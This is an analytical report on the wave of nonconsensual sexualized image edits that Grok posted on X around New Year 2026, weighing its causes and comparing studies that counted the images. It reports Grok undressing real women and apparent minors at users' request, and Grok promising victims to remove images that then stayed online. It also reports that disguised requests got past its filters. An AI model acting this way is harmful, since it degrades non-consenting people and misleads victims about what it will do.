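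The disguised requests only partly excuse the failure of Grok's safeguards. The Centre for Information Resilience found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated language with no purpose except to undress or degrade someone, and judged that such repetitive wording would be easy to identify and block. Such filters would not have stopped determined users for long, but they could have stopped many people who were only copying what they had seen. @Grok had begun refusing such requests once before, in May 2025.

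The commissioner found that the companies had released the editing feature without properly assessing its risks, and that the scale of the abuse showed that their safeguards were insufficient. Developers normally look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which testers send a model harmful requests under controlled conditions. In Nwachukwu's opinion, xAI had instead tested Grok "on people, en masse, on a public platform".

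## Musk's bikini picture and the surge at New Year

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk publicly asked Grok on X for a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok produced an image of his face on a body in a dark bikini, and Musk answered "Perfect". PetaPixel, which reproduced the exchange, wrote that Musk had "kicked off the viral bikini trend". The same day, he shared a Grok picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body laid over it, which Gizmodo describes as a rocket in a bikini. Musk joked that it was kind of hot, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. X and xAI had by then been investigating sexual images made with Grok for three days, but it is unclear whether Musk knew about the investigation.

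Musk kept joking into the new year. On Friday, January 2, he posted laugh-cry emojis in response to AI edits that showed famous people, including himself, in bikinis, Reuters reported. When a user compared their feed to a bar packed with women in bikinis, he replied with another laugh-cry emoji. On Saturday he shared a picture of a toaster in a red-striped bikini and wrote that he couldn't stop laughing about it. The post had over 8 million views within 24 hours, according to The Free Press Journal, and users were soon posting Starships, Cybertrucks and historical figures in bikinis.

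Musk controlled both companies, and he requested his own picture the same way other people were requesting pictures of strangers, although his made fun only of himself and the picture of a toaster in swimwear harmed nobody. He tagged @Grok in a public post, which didn't require the Edit image button.

### Before and after December 31

Conger and colleagues treat Musk's posts as the turning point, and their figures are the best evidence for it. Using data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, they counted 311,762 images that @Grok published in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. The daily average rose fourteenfold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000. A chart caption in a reprint of the article, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, puts the peak at nearly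 600,000 a day.

Those totals cover every picture the account posted, including harmless ones. Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 41% of the later images sexualized women, but they give no share for the nine days before, so the increase in sexualized images may have been larger or smaller than fourteenfold.

@Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and the peak was only about a fifth above the daily average, so the surge lasted more than a day. If @Grok never posted more than 600,000 images in a day, it must have posted over 300,000 on at least six of the nine days. Musk's first picture could have started the surge, but something else probably sustained it, such as his later posts, the news coverage or users copying one another.

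A second count suggests the rise had begun before Musk joined in. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew its sample from more than 4.6 million images that Grok publicly posted between December 29 and January 8, according to MLex. That period starts two days earlier than the *Times*' and ends on the same day, so the difference between the totals roughly measures what @Grok posted on December 29 and 30. The Center's extrapolated figures, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, imply a total of about 4.62 million. If "more than 4.4 million" means between 4.4 and 4.5 million, the nine quieter days divide roughly as follows.

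| Period | Images posted by @Grok | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| December 22–28 | 90,000 to 190,000 | 13,000 to 27,000 |
| December 29–30 | 120,000 to 220,000 | 60,000 to 110,000 |
| December 31–January 8 | more than 4.4 million | about 490,000 |

On these figures, @Grok's daily output had at least doubled before Musk's picture, and then rose another four to eight times. The first two rows are uncertain because they depend on subtracting one organization's total from another's, and the two may have collected posts differently. Both totals are over four million, so a small mismatch between them would greatly change the result for December 29 and 30. Still, the estimate fits with Copyleaks' report on December 31 that users had encountered the trend "over the last 48 hours".

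### Where the trend came from

Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) also traces the trend to some adult-content creators who, several days before it was published, had asked Grok to sexualize their own pictures to market themselves on X. Almost immediately, other users began making similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented. The actress Millie Bobby Brown was among the targets, and Grok put Momo, a member of the K-pop group TWICE, in a bikini.

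This origin is plausible because an adult performer's post reaches many people who want sexual pictures, and it would have shown them both the request and the result. The method worked just as well on people who, unlike the performer, hadn't consented. But Copyleaks doesn't name the performers or date their posts, and the only research it describes is a brief look through @Grok's public pictures that same day.

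Adult creators also joined in after the trend had started. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, observed that these creators, some of them AI-generated, seemed to account for a sizable part of the visible feed, and that they were trying to "ride the surge in attention" by having Grok undress their own pictures. Someone who saw these posts at the end of December could easily have thought that adult creators started the trend. The published counts of sexualized images therefore include some that were requested by the people shown in them.

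Other evidence puts the start earlier than "several days" before December 31. The Quint traced the wave back to December 17, and by December 27 one user in Southeast Asia was making such requests under post after post, several of which Grok fulfilled. Dupré's timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* cites an analysis by Garbage Day, a newsletter about internet culture. It found that between December 20 and 22, a growing number of users were getting pictures of scantily clad people from Grok and then immediately asking for more revealing ones. According to Dupré, the trend took off between December 28 and 31.

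esports.gg's *How "Hey Grok" turned X's AI into a sexualized free-for-all* reports that people had already been asking Grok to sexualize images for most of a year, and gives an example from June 2025 involving the gaming creator BrookeAB. @Grok had begun refusing some of these requests the month before, so the refusals had either lapsed or never covered everything.

Grok itself may have changed in December. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press that the problem snowballed late that month when Grok "apparently began granting" many requests to alter other people's pictures. If xAI had loosened a filter or updated the model in mid-December, more requests would have succeeded, and other users would have seen the results and copied them. That would explain why the trend picked up before the button existed.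 But the change is unconfirmed, because neither company has published figures on how often Grok refused before and after. More requests would also have produced more successes even if the filters had stayed the same.

Money may have encouraged people too. X shares revenue with paying subscribers whose posts draw engagement, and The Quint argues that this gave users a reason to keep producing shocking pictures, which they did without losing their payouts. X had been paying users this way long before December, so the payments can't explain the timing, but they could be why some people continued once they saw that bikini pictures attracted attention.

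### A quiet first week for the button

The Edit image button arrived on December 23 and 24, so it was available for at least seven of the nine days when @Grok was averaging 35,000 images a day. If the button had been enough to cause the surge, the surge should have started around Christmas. Free time over the holidays doesn't explain much either, because Christmas fell within the quieter period. The same objection applies to free access, which began on December 24, according to the South Carolina woman's lawsuit.

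A week's delay doesn't rule out the button as a cause. Trends that spread by imitation often stay small for some days and then grow very fast, and people need time to notice a new feature. The button may also have contributed indirectly, by showing people that Grok could alter a stranger's photograph. They could then have tagged @Grok instead of using the button, perhaps because others seemed to be doing so or because they wanted the woman to see the result. Some of this probably happened, but nobody seems to have asked the users.

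Tweet Binder's figures cover only pictures that @Grok posted, so people could have used the button heavily from Christmas Eve onward without adding to the total. The slow first week is therefore evidence about what caused the public surge, but almost none about the number of women whom users undressed in private.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada nevertheless connects the public flood to the button. Its ruling notes that the trouble arose mainly through @Grok and treats this as proof of "the heightened risk and harm that occurred when the 'Edit Image' button was introduced". The inference is hard to follow, because the button sent users away from X to standalone Grok. Harm done through @Grok is good evidence that @Grok was dangerous, but to blame the button one would also have to show, for instance, that it drew people's attention to editing and they then turned to @Grok.

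The commissioner may have got this step from the companies, which dated the abuse to the days after the button's launch. They were in a position to know, but @Grok had been altering women's photographs for months, so they also had an interest in describing the abuse as a sudden attack on a new feature. The commissioner didn't have to settle the matter, because the investigation was about consent and whether the companies' practices were appropriate, and neither depended on how users had come to Grok.

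Early news reports also blurred the two routes. PetaPixel credited Musk with starting the trend, but opened its article by saying that people had abused the new editing tool "within days". Its main example, the screenshot posted by Samantha Smith, shows a request to Grok in a thread. Digital Camera World credited the updated feature and said Musk had "even joined in" with a trend for celebrity bikini pictures. By that account, his picture came out of an existing trend and then helped it grow, which agrees with the earlier dates found by The Quint and Dupré.

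Of the candidates, Musk's posts fit the steepest part of the rise best. They came on the right day, reached an enormous audience and showed people the method used to make the pictures in the count. Users could also infer from them something about what the owner of X would tolerate. But the posts can't explain the requests of mid-December. The timing on December 31 is also less exact than it looks, because the daily totals count everything @Grok posted that day as "after" Musk's post, including pictures from the hours before it.

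Publicity came too late to start the surge but early enough to prolong it. Complaints and news stories alerted potential victims, but they also made more people aware of what Grok would do. On January 2, Reuters wrote that the spree appeared to have begun "over the past couple of days". By then the Australian rapper Iggy Azalea had said that Grok "seriously needs to go", and the Indian politician Priyanka Chaturvedi had written to her government's IT minister. French ministers had reported X to prosecutors, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*.

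### X's record traffic

On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that a surge of traffic over four days that month had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Conger and colleagues note that Bier didn't mention the images, but the timing suggests that the undressing pictures may have helped X's business.

The claim is weak evidence for that. Social Media Today found that the record counted only iPhones with a verified phone number on a major carrier. A very large news story also broke in those days, when the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reports at least 80,000 social media posts about the capture between January 3 and 6, with 806 million interactions. Its analysis covered Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, not X, but people on X were hardly talking about it less.

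X's other records also coincide with major news. Bier announced another "biggest day in X's history" after the military operation against Iran on February 28. X had already restricted Grok's image editing by then. *"X" Hits Record Usage Amid Regional Tensions* (Roya News, 2026) dates an earlier record to July 15, 2024, two days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally. Grok's pictures may have added to the traffic in January, but Bier's figures can't show by how much.

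### Data that could separate the causes

The simplest improvement would be to count @Grok's images by the hour instead of by the day. If Musk's picture set off the surge, the hourly count should start rising faster soon after he posted it. If the count was already climbing steeply that morning, his picture is less likely to have been the cause. Tweet Binder's data may be detailed enough for this, since every post on X has a timestamp.

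AI Forensics also has data that could help, with 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. That period includes six days before Musk's posts and two days from December 31 on. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal attire, but this overall share doesn't show whether undressing was already Grok's main use before Musk took part. If the sample followed the volume of posts, most of the images could have come from the last two days. Splitting the data at December 31 would show whether Musk's posts changed what people asked for or only how many people asked.

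To find out whether Grok became more compliant, researchers would need the requests it refused as well as those it fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues later collected both by using ten accounts to check @Grok's replies page at random times of day. They gathered about 60,000 conversations daily, keeping each user's request together with Grok's answer and any earlier post that gave it context. They could also use X's data to distinguish pictures Grok had made from those users had uploaded. The same method in December would have shown the daily refusal rate and how often people copied other people's requests. But they began on February 19, 2026, six weeks after X had limited image generation through @Grok to paying users.

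However, researchers couldn't measure the button's influence from public posts alone. They would need X's and xAI's own records of how many people clicked it each day, what share of them posted the result, and how many went on to tag @Grok. The companies could start by comparing people who clicked the button with similar users who never did, though people who try a new editing tool are probably keener on editing to begin with. The two-day rollout might offer a fairer comparison. If X switched the button on for some accounts before others, the companies could check whether the early group began tagging @Grok sooner. They could also check whether people who saw Musk's picture began tagging @Grok sooner than people who didn't. Counting clicks, unlike counting harmful images, doesn't require anyone to judge what is in a picture.

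## Grok's public media tab and the count of 6,700 images an hour

Every account on X has a media tab, a page that shows the pictures the account has posted. @Grok posts pictures that other users request, so its tab collected altered photographs of women from thousands of unrelated threads, and anyone could scroll through them.

### A gallery and a record

On January 2, 2026, Deccan Herald described users' screenshots of Grok's public media tab filled with altered photographs. WIRED had better evidence, screen recordings of the tab made on December 31 by an analyst who has tracked explicit deepfakes for years and asked not to be named. The recordings show harmless pictures too, but "an overwhelming number" of women in bikinis and lingerie.

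An altered picture in a thread mainly reaches people who follow the woman or are already reading the conversation. Grok's media tab also showed it to people with no connection to her. The tab probably spread the practice too, because visitors could see at a glance what Grok would make. But nobody seems to have measured how many people browsed the tab, and a picture could reach a large audience without it. In *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, Tenbarge describes a reply in which @Grok removed the headscarves of three Muslim women and put them in partly see-through dresses. The man who requested the picture had more than 180,000 followers, and it was viewed more than 700,000 times.

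Deepfakes are usually hard to count because people make most of them in private and scatter them across many sites. Here, a single account posted them all in public, with the time on each post. Researchers, or anyone else, could use the account's media tab to count the images posted in a ten-minute period without X's help.

The tab held only successful requests, and a picture alone didn't show whether the woman in it had asked for the edit herself. Like the Tweet Binder totals, the counts below leave out images people made privately with the Edit image button.

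Some of the private output became visible through Google, which had indexed pictures and videos that users of Grok's website had distributed with its "share" button. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* reports WIRED's finding that this material was more disturbing than what appeared on X. But the links came only from users who had shared something, so they can't show how much people made on the website.

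### When X hid the tab

X disabled the tab on New Year's Day, according to esports.gg. The article attributes the decision to Musk but quotes no announcement. Gamereactor's *Elon Musk's Grok AI removes media tab* also reports that the tab was unavailable "for a time", while Grok kept fulfilling the requests. The phrase "for a time" suggests X later restored the tab, but neither outlet gives a date.

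One report seems to contradict them. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* reproduces a Grok post from January 2 but ends by saying that Grok's image feed "remains public". It also says that Copyleaks reviewed the tab "earlier today", but that review took place on December 31. Tom's Guide probably wrote most of the text before X hid the tab and added the January 2 post in an update. The screenshots that Deccan Herald described could also have been a day or two old. X most likely hid the tab on about January 1, for an unknown period.

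Hiding the media tab removed the gallery but left every picture in its thread. It didn't end the surge either. By Conger and colleagues' count, @Grok averaged about 490,000 images a day through January 8. The tab may have helped the trend spread in late December, but users evidently didn't need it afterward. Observers could also monitor the account without it, since WIRED was still following its live output on January 6.

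### What deletion left behind

A picture on X has its own web address, separate from the post that displays it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that Grok's images remained accessible at those addresses after the posts were gone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Anyone who had saved the address could still open the picture and share it. A woman who saw that the post was gone could easily have believed that the picture was too.

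In two hours on December 31, the analyst gathered more than 15,000 web addresses of images Grok had created. WIRED later reviewed over a third of them and found that more than 2,500, perhaps close to half of those it tried, no longer worked. Nearly 500 others carried an "age-restricted adult content" notice and required a login. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are compatible if the analyst had saved links to posts instead of image files. The notices suggest this, because X normally puts them on posts.

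Many posts stayed up anyway. In The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, a 23-year-old student called Maddie describes waking on New Year's Day to an altered picture of herself. She had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove him and put her in a bikini, and another asked for something more revealing. Maddie and her friends reported the pictures but got no reply, and both were still online when Bloomberg published its story a week later. Other women argued with Grok in the threads. It often apologized and said it would remove the images, but in many cases they stayed up.

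A count also depends on when it is made, because posts get deleted. Most of the requests in Reuters' tally were gone within 90 minutes, so a researcher who looked a day later would have found fewer of them than one who counted them as they were posted.

### Counts from a few minutes of watching

The earliest published rate came from Copyleaks, whose staff browsed @Grok's photo tab on December 31. They looked for sexualized edits of women who seemed to be real, with no clear indication of consent. They found roughly one a minute and called the rate conservative.

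Copyleaks' rate of one sexualized image a minute was probably far too low as an estimate of everything @Grok was posting. If the analyst's 15,000 addresses came from pictures posted during those same two hours, @Grok was producing about 125 images a minute that day. One sexualized image a minute would then be less than 1% of the total, which doesn't fit the screen recordings at all. Copyleaks did a brief review by eye, and nobody can check 125 pictures a minute that way. Its finding is good evidence that the abuse was frequent and easy to find, but it can't be scaled up into a daily total.

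Reuters instead counted requests, finding 102 in ten minutes around midday US Eastern time on January 2, or about 610 an hour. Grok fully or partly met 28 of them, or about 170 an hour. Reporting the 102 requests as 102 pictures would overstate the confirmed output more than threefold. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge, and ten minutes at one time of day is a very small sample.

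When WIRED counted again on Tuesday, January 6, @Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, a rate of at least 1,080 an hour. None of the images showed nudity.

The Guardian also gave a figure for requests, reporting that by January 8 users were asking for bikini edits up to 6,000 times an hour. The magazine shado later cited the newspaper as saying that Grok "generated 6,000 images per hour", which wrongly treats every request as a finished picture. The mistake is easy to make because a well-known count of finished pictures, published by then, was nearly the same.

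### Genevieve Oh's 24 hours

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, made that count by analyzing the images that @Grok posted to X over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Bloomberg published her results on January 7. She found that @Grok was posting about 6,700 images an hour that she classed as sexually suggestive or nudifying. Because she covered a full day, her result didn't depend on which few minutes she chose, which was the main weakness of the shorter reviews.

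Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), on Bloomberg's own site, gives the rate as "about 6,700 every hour", or about 160,000 over 24 hours. Some accounts mistakenly give 6,700, or a rounded 6,000, as the daily total. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* says that Grok produced about 6,700 such images "in a 24-hour period". The mistake is understandable because Bloomberg's sentence mentions the 24-hour analysis before it gives the hourly rate.

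WIRED's count from January 6 supports reading the 6,700 figure as hourly. At 90 pictures every five minutes, @Grok would have passed 6,700 in a little over six hours, and WIRED counted only pictures of women in swimwear or less.

Tenbarge later published two more of Oh's figures. On January 7, the rate was over 7,700 sexualized images an hour. It was still more than 1,500 an hour after X began allowing only paying users to request images in replies on January 9.

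| Date | Counted by | What they counted | Result | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 | Copyleaks | Images: real-looking women, sexualized, no sign of consent | About 1 a minute | About 60 |
| January 2 | Reuters | Requests: bikini edits | 102 in 10 minutes | About 610 |
| January 2 | Reuters | Images: the same requests, fully or partly met | At least 28 in 10 minutes | At least 170 |
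| January 5–6 | Oh | Images: sexually suggestive or nudifying | 24-hour average | About 6,700 |
| January 6 | WIRED | Images: women in swimsuits or undressed | At least 90 in under 5 minutes | At least 1,080 |
| January 7 | Oh | Images: sexualized | Hourly rate | Over 7,700 |
| By January 8 | The Guardian | Requests: bikini edits | Hourly rate | Up to 6,000 |
| After the January 9 limit | Oh | Images: undressing, sexualized or with added nudity | Hourly rate | Over 1,500 |

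The counts rose from 60 images an hour to 6,700 in the first week of January mostly because the counters used different methods. Their definitions differed, and some looked at only a small part of what @Grok was posting. WIRED's and Oh's counts for the same day differ about sixfold. Only Oh's three figures come from one researcher, and they suggest a modest rise until January 7, then a fall of about 80% once most users could no longer get pictures in replies.

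### How far to trust the 6,700

Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. If that share applies to the same 24 hours, @Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, or 190,000 a day. That is well under half the daily average that Conger and colleagues found for December 31 to January 8. January 5 and 6 might have been unusually quiet, but Oh more likely missed some of the images.

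Her hourly figure therefore looks low, if anything. The *Times*' more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days comes to more than 8,000 an hour. Engadget gives the Center for Countering Digital Hate's average as 190 sexualized images a minute, or 11,400 an hour. The *Times* and the Center worked out these averages from samples, and the Center's includes pictures that users created from text alone.

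The 85% figure is weaker evidence than the hourly count, because it is higher than the share in any of the large samples. For instance, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of its images. Oh may have used a broader category, since a picture can be suggestive without showing much skin, but Bloomberg's report doesn't explain her criteria or how she sorted so many pictures.

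A count of sexualized images also misses some of the abuse. WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images made between January 6 and 9 and found that in about 5% of them, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added such clothing. Hijabs and saris were among the most common. Tenbarge notes that these edits are not always sexually explicit, so a researcher counting sexualized images could reasonably leave some of them out, even though the user plainly meant to humiliate the woman.

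### The comparison with five other sites

Bloomberg compared Oh's figure with one for deepfake websites. As reprinted by The Star, its article said the "other top five websites" produced an average of 79 undressed pictures an hour over the same day. That could mean 79 for each site, in which case the five made 395 an hour and @Grok made about 17 times as many. It could also mean 79 for all five together, in which case @Grok made about 85 times as many.

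Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, repeats the figure in equally ambiguous wording. TechSpot (2026) states explicitly that 79 is the combined number, and heise online reads it the same way, putting @Grok at "almost 100 times" the five platforms together. Both outlets relied on Bloomberg's report, so neither provides independent confirmation.

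Tenbarge, who had data directly from Oh, writes that X was "now" generating 20 times as much sexualized deepfake material as the top five sites combined. If X was generating 1,500 images an hour, its rate after the restriction, the five sites were generating about 75 between them, which is close to a combined 79. But if 79 is the average per site, the five sites total 395, and X's rate two days before the restriction, 7,700, is also about 20 times that. The word "now" suggests the lower rate, so 79 is probably the total for all five sites, though only Oh could confirm it.

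Either way, @Grok was far ahead of sites that existed for this purpose. But the comparison covers only publicly visible images. Oh's 79 an hour can hardly include what nudifying apps made for their users in private, and Graphika counted 24 million visitors a month to such services in 2023. Her data make a strong case that @Grok was publishing more of these images than any other site, but they don't show that it was making more than all the private tools combined.

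Grok added to the undressed images of some women that were already on older sites. An influencer who goes by BBJess told Bloomberg that websites had finally started taking down such images of her when Grok set off a new flood. The problem got worse after she criticized the deepfakes on X.

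## The studies of 20,000 images and what they found

Genevieve Oh estimated that 85% of @Grok's output was sexualized at the height of the trend, which is the highest published estimate. Three other groups sampled the account's pictures and found 53%, 65% and at least 41%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the groups looked at different days and used different definitions of the pictures they were counting.

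Two of the three samples contained 20,000 images each and are easy to confuse. AI Forensics published its results on January 5, 2026, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its own on January 22. Of the two, only the Center extrapolated from its sample to everything @Grok had posted. The widely repeated figure of three million sexualized images comes from the Center.

### AI Forensics' sample

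On January 2, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that the account had generated, all from December 25 to January 1. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) says that the collection was not exhaustive and used no content filter. The lack of a filter is a strength, because searching for words like "bikini" would have overrepresented pictures of people in bikinis. But Bouchaud doesn't explain how the posts were selected, so some pictures may have been more likely to be included than others. The collection also missed pictures that had disappeared before January 2. If sexual pictures disappeared faster than harmless ones, their true share was higher than the sample suggests.

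The 50,000 posts were mentions of every kind, although AI Forensics describes them all as requests for images in its later policy brief. Bouchaud used a language model, Mistral 14B, to sort them and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. Of all the mentions, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. Both figures include people who only had a question. Image requests probably followed much the same pattern, but Bouchaud gives no separate figure for them.

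The people who asked for images seem to have been mostly men. Software found a face in 30.2% of their profile pictures and classed 83.1% of those faces as male. First names appeared in 27% of their usernames, and 83.5% of those names were typically male. The two results agree closely, but each covers less than a third of the accounts, a limit missing from the brief's statement that 83% of requesters "appeared male". The share of men could be different among people who hide both their face and their name.

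The 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that can interpret pictures, classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether they were in minimal attire, and whether they were a recognizable public figure. People appeared in 94% of the images, and in 53% of all the images they were in minimal attire, meaning underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed a woman dressed this way.

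A manual check of 100 images confirmed these shares. A check that small would reveal large errors by the model, but not small ones. If the true share is 53%, a random sample of 100 images could easily contain from 43 to 63 showing people in minimal attire.

Gemini recognized public figures in only 6% of the images, most often Donald Trump, Elon Musk and the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi, Diego Maradona and Pelé. Bouchaud concludes that the great majority of images probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. That is likely, although Gemini may have missed some celebrities, and the 6% covers harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. Fontana and colleagues, who looked only at sexual edits and at a later period, classed about 24% of the people targeted as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. Those shares are also rough, because their model assigned the right public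 role in only 52% of the cases they checked.

Gemini judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined that group by hand and found 30 images, or 0.15% of the sample, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. The policy brief repeats the 2% with a footnote saying "Not necessarily in minimal attire", but it changes "18 years old or younger" to "under 18", even though the count still includes 18-year-olds.

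Gemini's age estimates also matter more here than in most collections of photographs. The women in the images had a median apparent age of 22.5, compared with 31.5 for the men, and 92% of the women looked younger than 30. Because so many women were near the threshold, an error of even two years in either direction could move many pictures across it.

### The Center's random sample

The Center for Countering Digital Hate studied the period from December 29 to January 8, which includes the height of the surge and overlaps with AI Forensics' period by only four days. The center drew its 20,000 images at random from more than 4.6 million that Grok had publicly posted on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Because the sample was random, researchers can calculate how far it is likely to differ from the full set.

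Gilmour (2026) writes in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* that the Center assessed the output of the new Edit image feature from its launch. But all 4.6 million images were publicly posted by @Grok's own account, so they probably include few or none of the pictures people made with the button.

According to the definition Engadget quotes, the Center counted a photorealistic image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, showed a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", or depicted sexual fluids. By this definition, 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) were sexualized. Of these, 101 (0.5% of the full sample) appeared to show children.

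Accounts differ on how far people or software made these judgments. A spokesperson for the Center called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. The Center's results table, which The Decoder reproduces, labels both counts as "AI-assisted". Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* mentions both automated tools and manual review, and says the researchers confirmed the cases of people who appeared to be under 18. Most likely, software sorted all 20,000 images and people then checked some, including those of apparent children.

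### From 20,000 images to three million

The Center's figures imply that Grok posted about 4,621,000 images in total, so each of the 20,000 images in the sample represents about 231. At that ratio, the 12,995 sexualized images in the sample scale up to 3,002,712, and the 101 sexualized images of apparent children scale up to 23,338.

Both results look exact, but another random draw of 20,000 images would have produced slightly different ones. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance difference, is

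√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 65% in a sample of 20,000 images, the standard error is about 0.34 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, from 64.3% to 65.6%. Scaled up, that is 2.97 to 3.03 million sexualized images, so sampling error hardly affects the estimated total.

Sampling error affects the estimate for children much more. For a rare event, the standard error of a count is close to the square root of the count, or about 10 for 101 images. The 95% range is therefore about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. One more or one fewer picture of a child in the sample would have changed the published estimate by 231 images.

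These ranges assume that every image was classified correctly, which no AI tool manages. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the AI news site Creati.ai, gives the Center's tool an F1 score of 95%, which seems to be the only published measure of its performance. F1 combines the share of flagged images that were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the tool flagged. At 95%, false flags and missed images together would equal about a tenth of the sexualized images the tool caught.

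The tool's errors could have made the estimate of three million too high or too low. If it flagged some harmless pictures but never missed a sexualized one, the true total was about 2.7 million. If it only missed sexualized pictures, the total was about 3.3 million. Equal numbers of each error would cancel out. The range from 2.7 to 3.3 million is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling, and it is based on a score from a secondary source that doesn't describe how the tool was tested.

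Fontana and colleagues used a model to flag 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok appeared to have complied. A researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526. Without that review, their estimate would have been 5.3% of image conversations instead of about 3%. Their model had a harder task than the Center's tool, because it had to interpret the request and compare two pictures, so the Center's tool may have been much more reliable.

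The F1 score doesn't apply directly to the 101 pictures of apparent children, because people confirmed those. Their review would have removed adults whom the software had mistaken for children, but it wouldn't have found children the software had missed unless the reviewers also checked the pictures it hadn't flagged. They had to judge age by eye. The Independent quotes the Center's standard as "clearly under the age of 18", which should have kept out most borderline cases but probably also excluded some older teenagers.

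People often mix up the two studies' figures for young people. Applying AI Forensics' 2% to 4.6 million images would give about 92,000, four times the Center's estimate, but most of that 2% showed young people who were not in minimal attire. The 30 images that Bouchaud found by hand are much more comparable to the Center's 101. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the threefold gap between them. The Center also counted sexual poses, and most of its images came from later in the surge, when users may have been asking for different things. Bouchaud looked only at pictures that Gemini had already judged to show someone 18 or younger.

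### The *Times*' half a million images

Conger and colleagues used a far larger sample for *The New York Times*, 525,000 images that @Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, and another judged whether those images were sexual. Their article links to Grounding DINO, an open-source model that finds things in a picture from a written description, and to OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects sexual and other unwanted content. The reporters then reviewed a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts most likely contained sexualized images of women. They applied that share to the 4.4 million images posted from December 31 to January 8 and estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women.

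The sample is 26 times the size of the Center's. If it was random, the sampling error on the 41% would be little more than a tenth of a percentage point. But a larger sample doesn't correct for a model that consistently makes the same mistake, and the article gives neither an error rate for the model nor an explanation of how the *Times* chose the 525,000. The *Times* calls its estimate of 1.8 million conservative, so it is best read as a minimum. The *Times* also had to assume that December 31 and January 8, which it didn't sample, resembled the week in between.

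The 41% is close to the 43% of AI Forensics' images that showed women in minimal attire. This agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different models and the periods they studied overlap only on January 1. The Center's result is harder to reconcile with theirs. If women made up 81% of the Center's sexualized images, as they did of AI Forensics' images in minimal attire, then 53% of the Center's sample showed sexualized women, which would scale to about 2.4 million images.

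Part of the gap could come from the Center's broader definition, which includes clothed people in sexual poses. OpenAI's moderation tool may also have passed over some plain bikini pictures that the Center's definition would automatically include. AI Forensics' sample also began at Christmas, before most users had joined in. Nobody has run the three methods on the same images, so it is unclear how much each of these differences matters.

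*The Independent* credits the Center with a figure of "almost two million" for women, but the Center's results table has no row for women. *The Independent* may have taken the number from the *Times*' estimate of 1.8 million. heise online's *Analyses* combines the two estimates into a range of 1.8 to 3 million "sexualized deepfakes", but the lower one covers only women over nine days and the higher one covers everybody over 11 days.

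### The estimates side by side

| Study | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Share | Scaled total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25–January 1 | 20,000, with no content filter | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | 53% | None | None |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | 20,000, random | Photorealistic people in sexual situations, underwear or swimwear, or sexual fluids | 65% | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
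| The Center, apparent children | December 29–January 8 | The same 20,000 | The same, with a person who appeared under 18 | 0.5% | 23,000 | 88 |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7, scaled to December 31–January 8 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Oh | January 5–6 | @Grok's posts over 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 160,000 in 24 hours | 6,700 |

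The hourly averages depend heavily on the dates. The Center's period includes December 29 and 30, when @Grok posted far less than it did a day later. If the Center's 65% also held for the nine days the *Times* studied, @Grok posted about 13,200 sexualized images an hour during those days.

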